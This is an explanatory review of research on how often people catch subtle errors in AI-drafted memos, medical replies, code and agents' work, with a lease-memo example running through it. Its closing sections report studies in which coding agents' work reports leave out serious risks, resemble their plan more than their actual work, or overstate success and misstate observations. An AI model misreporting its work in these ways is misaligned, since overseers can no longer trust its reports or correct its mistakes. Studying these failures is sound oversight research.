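# How reliably people catch and correct subtle errors in AI output

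## What does a reader have to do to catch a subtle error?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft much of what people used to write themselves, including messages, reports, computer code, and legal and medical advice. These drafts sometimes contain mistakes. The usual safeguard is a *final reader*, the last person to see the output before anyone uses it, whose job includes catching its errors. Some errors are easy to see, such as a sentence that breaks off halfway, but a *subtle error* leaves the output looking complete and plausible, so finding it takes a deliberate check.

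*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said that they check results at least some of the time. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, often through a search engine. These self-reported habits are weak evidence of how many errors people find, because someone can check every output and look in the wrong place each time.

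Suppose a tenant who rents a shop asks an adviser how much notice will end the lease. The adviser passes the question to a model, which drafts a one-page memo with a notice period, the section of the statute it comes from, the form the notice must take and how to deliver it. The memo rests on an unstated assumption that the lease is residential. Everything in it is true of residential leases, but commercial leases usually fall under different rules, many of them in the contract itself, so the memo is wrong for this tenant. The adviser is the final reader, and if she sends it on, the tenant may owe rent on an empty shop.

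### Four steps

To stop that memo, the adviser has to suspect that something may be wrong, choose what to check, recognise the error when she looks at it, and correct it. Doing one of these well doesn't guarantee that she will do the next one well.

Similarly, a human referee of a mathematical proof first suspects a step and then checks whether the error is real and fatal, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OSVerify, an automated proof-checking system, copies this process with two AI agents, one that proposes possible errors and another that judges each proposal. It is designed this way partly because errors are easier to confirm than to find. Language models that fail to locate a mistake in an argument can often correct it once someone tells them where it is. The error in the lease memo is also hard to find but easy to confirm. Anyone who asked the adviser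 whether the lease was residential would get the right answer at once, but nothing in the memo prompts a reader to ask.

Readers who check only when something looks wrong can miss subtle errors. Among Kelley and colleagues' respondents, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. This works for obvious errors, but the researchers warn that it may lead people to skip checking altogether when an output contains only errors that are hard to spot, as the lease memo does. Fluent prose makes such errors harder to catch. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. The study combined scores with qualitative observation, so it is better evidence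 of how checking fails than of how often it fails. A reader can also decide to check before seeing anything odd, as some of Kelley's respondents do because the work goes to a client or their employer requires it.

Suppose the adviser decides to check the memo but has time to check only some of its claims. She picks the obvious candidates, the number and the citation, and both are correct because the section exists and contains that notice period. She now trusts the memo more than before, having checked only claims that were correct. Some kinds of output also take more effort to check than others. In a review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts software that marks a spot on a scan, which a doctor can inspect quickly, with a diagnosis in fluent prose, which takes much the same reasoning to check as to reach independently. Sánchez offers this contrast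 as a hypothesis for why AI help has improved detection in screening more clearly than it has improved open-ended diagnosis, but no trial in the review tested it. A legal memo is more like the written diagnosis than the marked spot.

Readers can miss an error even when the evidence is in front of them. When the adviser opened the statute to confirm the figure, she may well have had the line that limits the section to dwellings on her screen, but she was looking for a number. Psychologists call a similar lapse the Moses illusion, after a question that asks how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* recounts the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson told participants beforehand that some questions might be distorted. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing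 the relevant fact. Emphasizing the error helped only partly. When the researchers moved the false name to the front of a statement and asked whether the statement was true, the figure fell to 26.5%.

Other readers fail to recognise an error because they lack the knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a person who monitors a complex process needs to know how it should behave, which takes special training or special displays. An adviser who has never handled a commercial lease could examine the residential assumption and see nothing wrong with it.

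After finding the error, the adviser has to correct it by working out the right answer, probably from the lease itself, and replacing everything that followed from the wrong one. Adding the word "commercial" to the memo would not be enough, because the period, the form and the method of delivery all depended on the assumption. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control rooms. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, but their skills fade if they mostly watch.

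### Kinds of subtle error

Someone checking a draft will find it more useful to group errors by the evidence that exposes them than to use researchers' more detailed categories. Oliveira and colleagues, for example, distinguish factual, referential, semantic, contextual and several other kinds of error in model output.

| Kind of error | Example in a lease memo | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | The notice period is a month too short | The statute or contract that contains the figure |
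| Invented source | The memo cites a court ruling that does not exist | A search for the ruling in a legal database |
| Omission | The memo leaves out the rule that notice must be in writing | A list of what the memo has to cover, drawn up independently of it |
| Unwarranted assumption | The model took the lease to be residential | The facts of the case, from the file or from the tenant |

An *unwarranted assumption* is something the output relies on that neither the request nor the evidence supports. Sources need a little more care than the table suggests, because a model can also cite a real ruling for a point the ruling does not contain. A search will only show that the ruling exists, so the reader has to read it to catch the error.

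Omissions are harder to catch than wrong figures or invented sources because they leave nothing on the page for a reader to look up. The clearest measurement of this difference comes from machine reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The team built pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single known flaw, and measured how often the checker scored the flawed note lower (chance would give 0.5). Across eight designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing one. Rewording the instructions did little. Listing the facts that the transcript established and then looking for each of them in the note helped, but the more sensitive of the team's two methods still caught only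 36.9% of the notes with an omission.

Whether people share this weakness is less certain. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Perhaps physicians know what a note should contain because they have written many. Research outside medicine is less encouraging. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* describes broad evidence that people rely on the information presented to them and ignore what is missing, though a cue that something may be missing helps. Similarly, *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports that people rarely consider what information they may lack, so they assume they have enough.

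*The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, a work on how language carries unstated content, holds that readers will notice doubtful information when a text states it and may miss it when the text presupposes it. The Moses question, for example, asks only for the number of animals and presupposes that Moses took them. If the lease memo had opened with "this lease is residential", the adviser would have objected immediately. Because the memo only assumes this, she could check every sentence against the statute and find nothing wrong. To find the error, she has to ask what must be true of the tenant for the memo to apply, and then compare the answer with the file.

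### Counting what gets caught

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers usually need to know in advance where the errors are, so they often plant them. A planted error is called a *seeded error*. The *catch rate* is the share of the errors present that the reviewer notices. A *false alarm* is a flag or objection to something correct. A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. One automated method that Fox and colleagues tried flagged 98.7% of the error-free notes.

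For whoever uses the finished work, the number that matters is the *escape rate*, the share of finished pieces that still contain an error after review. For work with at most one error per piece,

escape rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If 100 of 1,000 memos contain an error and the reader catches 40% of the errors, 60 memos go out wrong. The escape rate, meaning the share of all memos that go out with an error, is 6%.

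The formula assumes that the reader repairs every error she notices and adds none of her own. Suppose instead that she succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, given success at the steps before. She then notices about 51% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and corrects about 41%, so the formula should use 41%. Longer work is harder to clear of errors. If a report contains three errors and the reader has an independent 40% chance of correcting each, at least one survives in 94% of cases.

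Overall accuracy, the share of outputs that a reviewer judges correctly, can be high even when the catch rate is low. In the batch of 1,000 memos, an adviser who approves everything unread judges 900 of them correctly, so her accuracy is 90% even though her catch rate is zero. If only 1% of the memos were wrong, her accuracy would be 99%, so overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well someone reviews as the drafts improve.

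In one aviation experiment, an automated aid improved people's overall performance but made them much worse at catching the events it didn't announce. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, describes how 80 students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew it was not completely reliable. They responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for the students without the aid. But on the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for the others, which means they caught about 59% of these events rather than 97%.

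### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or judging for oneself. Interest in it grew out of process control and aviation. Bainbridge had pointed out that it is odd to install automatic control because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, later studied the bias in simulated flight.

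Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's advice without verifying it, or against other evidence. Suppose the adviser's software highlights doubtful passages and highlights nothing in the lease memo. If she misses a mistake because she takes the lack of highlights to mean the memo is correct, she makes an error of omission. If she sends out the memo's notice period without checking it against the shop lease open on her desk, she makes an error of commission. Both terms describe the reader's mistakes, whereas an omission in the table above is a gap in the draft.

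*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, on software that warns doctors about drug interactions, notes that some people make errors of commission, following wrong advice, even after consulting the information that would expose it. These people look at the right information but don't recognise that the advice is wrong.

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer or draft, whoever produced it, on a person's later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes how people start from an initial value and typically adjust too little, even when they have watched a wheel of fortune produce that value. Anchoring can therefore distort a correction as well as a check. An adviser who has discovered that the lease is commercial, and must now estimate a sensible notice period, may start from the memo's figure and adjust it slightly, even though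 that figure has no bearing on a commercial lease.

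## How many errors do people catch in drafted text and advice?

Researchers measured how well people inspect each other's work long before language models existed. Whether a catch rate for AI drafts is low is hard to judge without those measurements, because careful readers also miss many errors in human work.

### Errors in human-made work

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects error detection rates from several fields. People who proofread for spelling catch 81% of simple errors and 66% of more complex ones, and they do worse on long words and difficult material. Across nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets, the average detection rate was 60%. People are much better at avoiding errors than at catching them, and get 95% to 99% of small steps right when they write, calculate or fill in spreadsheet cells. Someone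 who has a model write a draft and then checks it is therefore left with the task that people do less well.

Catch rates vary widely around the 60% average, depending on the error. Panko describes a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Half of the errors had catch rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. Even the simplest ones got past more than 40% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. Panko adds that omissions are especially dangerous because people rarely detect them, above all when they come from misreading the situation. The error in the lease memo is similar because it starts from a wrong picture of the tenant. Experience also helps less than one might expect. In a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, people who knew spreadsheets well finished their inspection sooner but found no more errors than those who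 didn't.

In an earlier experiment, Panko (1999, *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected the same spreadsheet again in groups of three, which raised the figure to 83%. The groups only pooled what their members had already found and caught no new errors, and one group lost an error that a member had caught. If the three students in a group had missed errors independently of one another, they would have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone, so extra readers help less than they would if their misses were independent.

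The students were also overconfident when they inspected alone. Panko argues that people know about the errors they fix but not how many remain, so each correction makes them more confident. Readers' confidence in their own checking is therefore poor evidence of the share of errors they catch.

Peer review is closer to checking a memo or a recommendation, because the reviewer has to judge an argument as well as look for slips. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomised 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, to test whether training helped them find errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into papers and sent them out for review. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each of three papers. On average they spotted 2.58 to 3.0 of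 the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. This may understate what they could find, because a reviewer who already has grounds to reject a paper has little reason to list its other flaws.

Some specialists may do far better. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle but clinically important errors, which would mean they catch at least 90%. The article cites this figure as background from earlier work, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above. It could still be right, because a radiology report is short and in a familiar format, and the people who check it write such reports every day.

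### Physicians and AI-drafted messages

An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, closely resembles the final reader's job. According to PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 messages like those patients send through a clinic's website, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

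Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

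At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. On average, a physician caught about a third of the four faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of checking would overlook these missed errors.

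Physicians caught the missed emergency about as often as the other errors. Five of the 20 noticed that the draft about the child had missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any other error. The misspelt medicine might have been expected to be easier to catch, because the typo is visible on the page. The draft about the child reads well and is wrong only because it assumes a stomach bug. To catch that error, a physician has to return to the patient's message and consider what else could explain the symptoms. But 20 physicians are too few to establish whether the catch rates really are similar. Seven catches out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 57%.

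In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use, and 14 that they were accurate. This good opinion was partly justified, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no error. But the physicians had difficulty identifying the four with errors, and their favourable view of the drafts as a whole did not help them do so.

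Four of the 18 drafts were wrong, an error rate of 22%. Physicians missed two thirds of the errors, so the escape rate was about 15%, or nearly three wrong replies per physician.

This experiment alone doesn't show that the physicians did badly because an AI had written the drafts. They caught about the same share of errors as the BMJ's reviewers caught in papers by human researchers. They also had a draft for every message, so we don't know how they would have answered without one. Some might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug from the message alone.

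### Advice that misleads people who would have been right

Finding out how much harm wrong advice does requires a comparison with people who work without it. The researchers behind one such experiment describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past cases from intensive care and rate, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. A good judge would give high ratings to the emergencies and low ratings to everyone else. The AI was an early-warning tool rather than a system that drafts text, and participants saw it in four versions:

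- no AI at all
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- a display of the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop would mean the ratings didn't separate the two groups at all, and a larger drop would mean participants showed more concern for the safe patients than for the emergencies. The tool performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. When it gave a misleading prediction for one of these cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

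Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. Seeing evidence alongside a wrong prediction did not protect participants from the error, perhaps because the AI had also chosen which evidence to highlight.

The researchers warn that average performance can conceal failures of this kind. Based on their figures, if every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the tool would still raise average performance as long as no more than about three in ten predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might buy the tool, and its nurses would then misjudge some emergencies they used to recognise.

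No one had to mark a prediction as right or wrong, so these percentages don't measure how many errors people caught. Follow-up analyses suggested, though, that participants could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong. Nearly all participants were students, but even experienced people are only partly protected from AI errors, at least in radiology. In a mammogram study that Sánchez reviews, the share of scans that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

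*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a language model and 758 practising consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Although the article was published in 2026, the working paper dates from September 2023 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), and the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

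About half of the consultants (373) had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua's team designed the case so that consultants would do well on it, while a model given the same instructions and materials would reach the wrong conclusion.

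Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had an introduction to writing prompts. Together, the two AI groups were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They also finished sooner than the consultants without AI, by 18% without the introduction and 30% with it. The introduction may have made people less accurate by encouraging them to rely on GPT-4, but the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level.

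Although 60% to 71% of the consultants with AI still got the right answer, the share who caught the model's error was probably lower, because some may have worked out the answer themselves or never asked the model for a recommendation. The drop in accuracy is a safer measure. Consultants with AI were correct between a sixth and three tenths less often than those without it.

The other half of the participants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, from product ideas to press releases, and those who had it produced work of about 32% higher quality than those who didn't. To a consultant, the brand case would have looked like the same kind of work.

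Readers could not rely on poor writing to spot the errors either. Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked graders who did not know the right answer to score the brand recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence on a ten-point scale. Consultants without AI averaged 5.9, and the two AI groups averaged 6.9 and 7.3. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. In a real firm, a manager would probably read the recommendation next, and the text containing the consultants' missed errors would be better written than usual.

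### Clinical notes and legal filings

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which draft the clinical note from a consultation for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, a companion to their study of machine checkers, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors these drafts contain. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Two AI reviewers then tried to refute every suspected error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented details of the patient's identity. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

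The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. On a sample of the notes, the same AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A clinic needs to settle what counts as an error before it can measure how many are caught and how many escape.

If clinicians corrected a third of the faulty notes, in line with the physicians in Biro's experiment, about 21% of all notes would enter the medical record with an error. Clinicians might well do better, because they took part in the conversation and can compare the note with their memory of it. A pilot by Taylor and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, provides slight evidence of this. Physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them, close to the 15.4% that Fox's team found in its notes. The notes and the scribes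 differed, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, and the number grows each year despite the threat of sanctions. Lawyers and self-represented litigants submitted these filings even though an invented ruling is one of the easier errors to expose. The count doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations people removed before filing.

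Liu and colleagues also planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, but they used the excerpts to test AI checkers. A test of human readers would need similar material. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, did best, catching 84.4% of the errors when it could investigate each excerpt in several steps. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only 55.0%. Given the catch rate, this implies that roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. All five models tested had trouble with the subtler categories of error.

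### Comparing the figures

| Task | Reviewers | Errors | Result | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading for spelling | Pooled data | Varied | 81% of simple errors caught, 66% of complex ones | None |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet | 60 students | 8 | 63% caught alone, 83% in groups of three | None |
| Reviewing a medical paper | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper | 9 major | 29% to 33% of major errors caught | None |
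| Answering patients' messages | 20 physicians | 4 | About 33% caught | Draft replies (study published 2025) |
| Rating intensive-care patients | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Varied over 10 cases | 96% to 120% worse than without AI when predictions were most misleading | Early-warning tool (study published 2025) |
| Recommending a brand | 244 consultants with AI | 1 | 60% to 71% right, against 84.5% without AI | GPT-4 (April 2023) |

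Single readers in these experiments caught roughly three to six in ten errors of substance, as opposed to spelling, whether or not AI had produced the work. The physicians' 33% is at the low end of that range. The nurse and consultant experiments also show that wrong advice can lead people to misjudge things they would have judged correctly alone. An inspection experiment can't detect this, because everyone in it starts from the finished work.

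The rows differ in too many ways to rank them more closely. The students with the spreadsheet only had to look for errors, whereas the physicians had to answer patients. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, a researcher would have to give similar readers the same errors and tell only some of them that a machine wrote the text. The table's catch rates also leave out false alarms.

The artificial conditions probably bias the results in both directions. More than one in five of the physicians' drafts contained an error. If drafts in a real clinic were wrong less often, physicians might check them even less carefully, and Biro's team suspected that long runs of sound drafts had already had that effect in the experiment. On the other hand, a careless reply in the experiment could not harm a patient, and a physician worried about a real child can open the medical record or telephone the family.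 The consultants did worse with the model than without it even though they had more at stake. Their firm told supervisors who the top 20% were, and the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

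## How many errors do people catch in code and in agents' work?

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms, and then reports what it did. Suppose the adviser asks an agent to end the tenant's lease. The agent works out a notice period, completes the form, emails it to the landlord and reports that it has served notice. The adviser can inspect the form and the email, but she doesn't know which documents the agent opened, or whether it opened the lease. She has to judge the work from the result and the agent's summary, having seen few of the steps.

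Most of the evidence about this kind of checking comes from programming, where agents are common and software logs each of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, but the median report contained only four claims.

Many changes that agents make to code may get little human attention. Developers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before the change is added. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. About 16% had a recorded review by a person, and 61% had no recorded review. People could have checked more than 16%, because they can read a pull request without leaving a comment.

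Programmers have trouble judging even single lines of AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers had to decide whether the rule was right. They caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of the correct ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

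One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. Its faulty assertion counted repeated items, so it would have rejected the right answer for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. The assertion worked whenever the first list had no repeats, which makes the mistake easy to overlook. Plain English explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall, and poor explanations left them more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may make different kinds of errors.

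### Defects that pass the tests

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when code passes its tests but is wrong. Its results cover 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each worked on six short programming tasks. In every task, an agent wrote one function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. They also had to run automatic checks and could submit the code only once it passed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

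The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the remaining two it had a visible failure, meaning that the checks failed and a comment described the problem. Participants completed one task of each type, saw the results for their three solutions, and then completed three more.

In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). In the second, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%). Across both rounds they fixed 39%, slightly more than the third of faulty drafts that physicians caught in Biro's experiment. They readily identified the visible failures, but this is weak evidence of vigilance because a comment described each one and they could not continue without a pass.

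In one task, the function had to calculate how much each club member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges leave it unchanged. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them, so it would have returned $40 instead of zero for a $40 charge that had been refunded. A participant who reran the example in the instructions might not have noticed. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the defect, because the code handled cancellations correctly. To find it, a participant had to test a refund or read the lines that dealt with refunds.

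Nine of the 12 participants who faced this defect fixed it, the highest share for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest defect, in which timetable code merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended. As with Panko's spreadsheets, the catch rate depended heavily on the error.

Few participants simply accepted the agent's code. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did more than run the required checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

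- In 6, the participant ran only the required checks.
- In 28, the participant checked something else, but nothing that exposed the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Choosing what to check caused by far the most trouble of the four steps that a final reader has to complete. Many of the 28 participants' checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The improvement in the second round fits this pattern: participants were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%. Participants may have learned where to look from seeing their first results. Practice may also have helped, and the study's design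 can't separate the two effects.

Like Panko's students, the participants were overconfident. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence stayed high in the second round, after many had learned that a solution they had handed over was wrong. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

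Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect, so making people spend twice as long wouldn't necessarily lead them to catch the defects they missed.

Skill in Python helped. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginners' figure amounts to two fixes in 12 tasks, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend fits the idea that people need to understand code to check it. Frequent experience delegating work to AI agents made no measurable difference to how well people caught the agent's mistakes.

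A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and even if the tasks were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 38%. Overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round. Dissanayake and colleagues call the effect suggestive, and it needs testing in a larger experiment.

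Short tasks with planted defects differ from real programming in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. A developer may know a real project well, but it contains far more code to check, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant. Evidence from one company is more reassuring. If reviewers were missing unusually many defects in AI-written code, its authors should have to fix it more often afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that authors submitted more bug fixes in the week after an AI-labelled pull request, but their submissions of new features rose by almost as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. This is only a rough check because the comparison can't link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

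### Assumptions in an agent's web research

Agents also make unwarranted assumptions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

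In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two users noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

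In a second experiment, 12 people judged answers the agent had already produced. They caught between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen presented the agent's work, and accepted 83% to 100% of the right ones. The groups were small and the tasks differed between displays, but the catch rates are similar to those for code.

### What an agent's report leaves out

The reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Omitting the rest isn't necessarily a fault, since a report that listed every action would be as long as the log, and a developer rarely needs to know about each file the agent opened. An omission matters if the missing information would have changed the reader's judgement.

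Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They had agents work on 37 programming tasks in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, running tests and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts, such as failed attempts, decisions and known risks, from the full record of the work and wrote questions about them. Readers who had only the user's instructions and the agent's reports scored 52.0% on 4,799 questions, compared with 92.7% for readers who had the full record.

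These readers were language models. People checked some of the answers and judged how well the reports covered a sample of facts, but the team ran no experiment with users. The 52.0% therefore measures how much a patient reader could extract from the reports. A person who skims them would probably learn less, and a developer who knows the project might infer some of what they leave out.

The 52.0% figure is not a catch rate either, because many of the questions concern details that a supervisor could do without, such as the names of the agent's test scripts. Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that mattered for supervision. On the questions that both models picked, readers of the reports still scored 36 points lower than readers of the full record. The gap was 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks in which the agent's fix passed independent tests, so a report can be incomplete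 even when the repair succeeds.

Reports often mentioned facts too vaguely to be useful. Two people examined a sample of the facts that report readers had failed to recover. One attributed 55% of the gap to vague mentions, and the other 59%. Brevity was only part of the reason, since readers' scores rose by about eight points when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length.

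Some of the missing facts were serious. In one task involving Django, a widely used web framework, the agent discovered that some sites could return a server error if a user changed their password and then opened the site on another device. Its reports didn't convey this, although its latest instruction was to assess the remaining risks. A developer who read them would have had no reason to look for the problem.

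Agents' reports may also be least informative when the work has departed from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's stated plan, log and final report. Reports matched the work when agents kept to their plans, but when agents departed from them, the reported steps tended to resemble the plan more than the actual work. The comparison used broad types of action, such as reading or writing a file, so it doesn't establish that particular claims were false.

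### False and unsupported claims

A report can also contain claims that the agent's own records contradict or fail to support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) call such reports unfaithful in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sorted 339 claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. The claims came from real conversations in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then conceded or corrected it.

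| Category | Share of claims | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100 | A new search, or the code behind the search page |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 | A count of the files |
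| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent explained a missing message by claiming that a tool never prints it in trial runs | A trial run in which the message appears |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request that had closed an hour before the fix existed | The history of the pull request |

Agents made most of these claims after doing real work. In another case of overstated success, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done. But it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about was still out of date. The passing tests were evidence that the code worked, but they didn't check where the agent had sent it.

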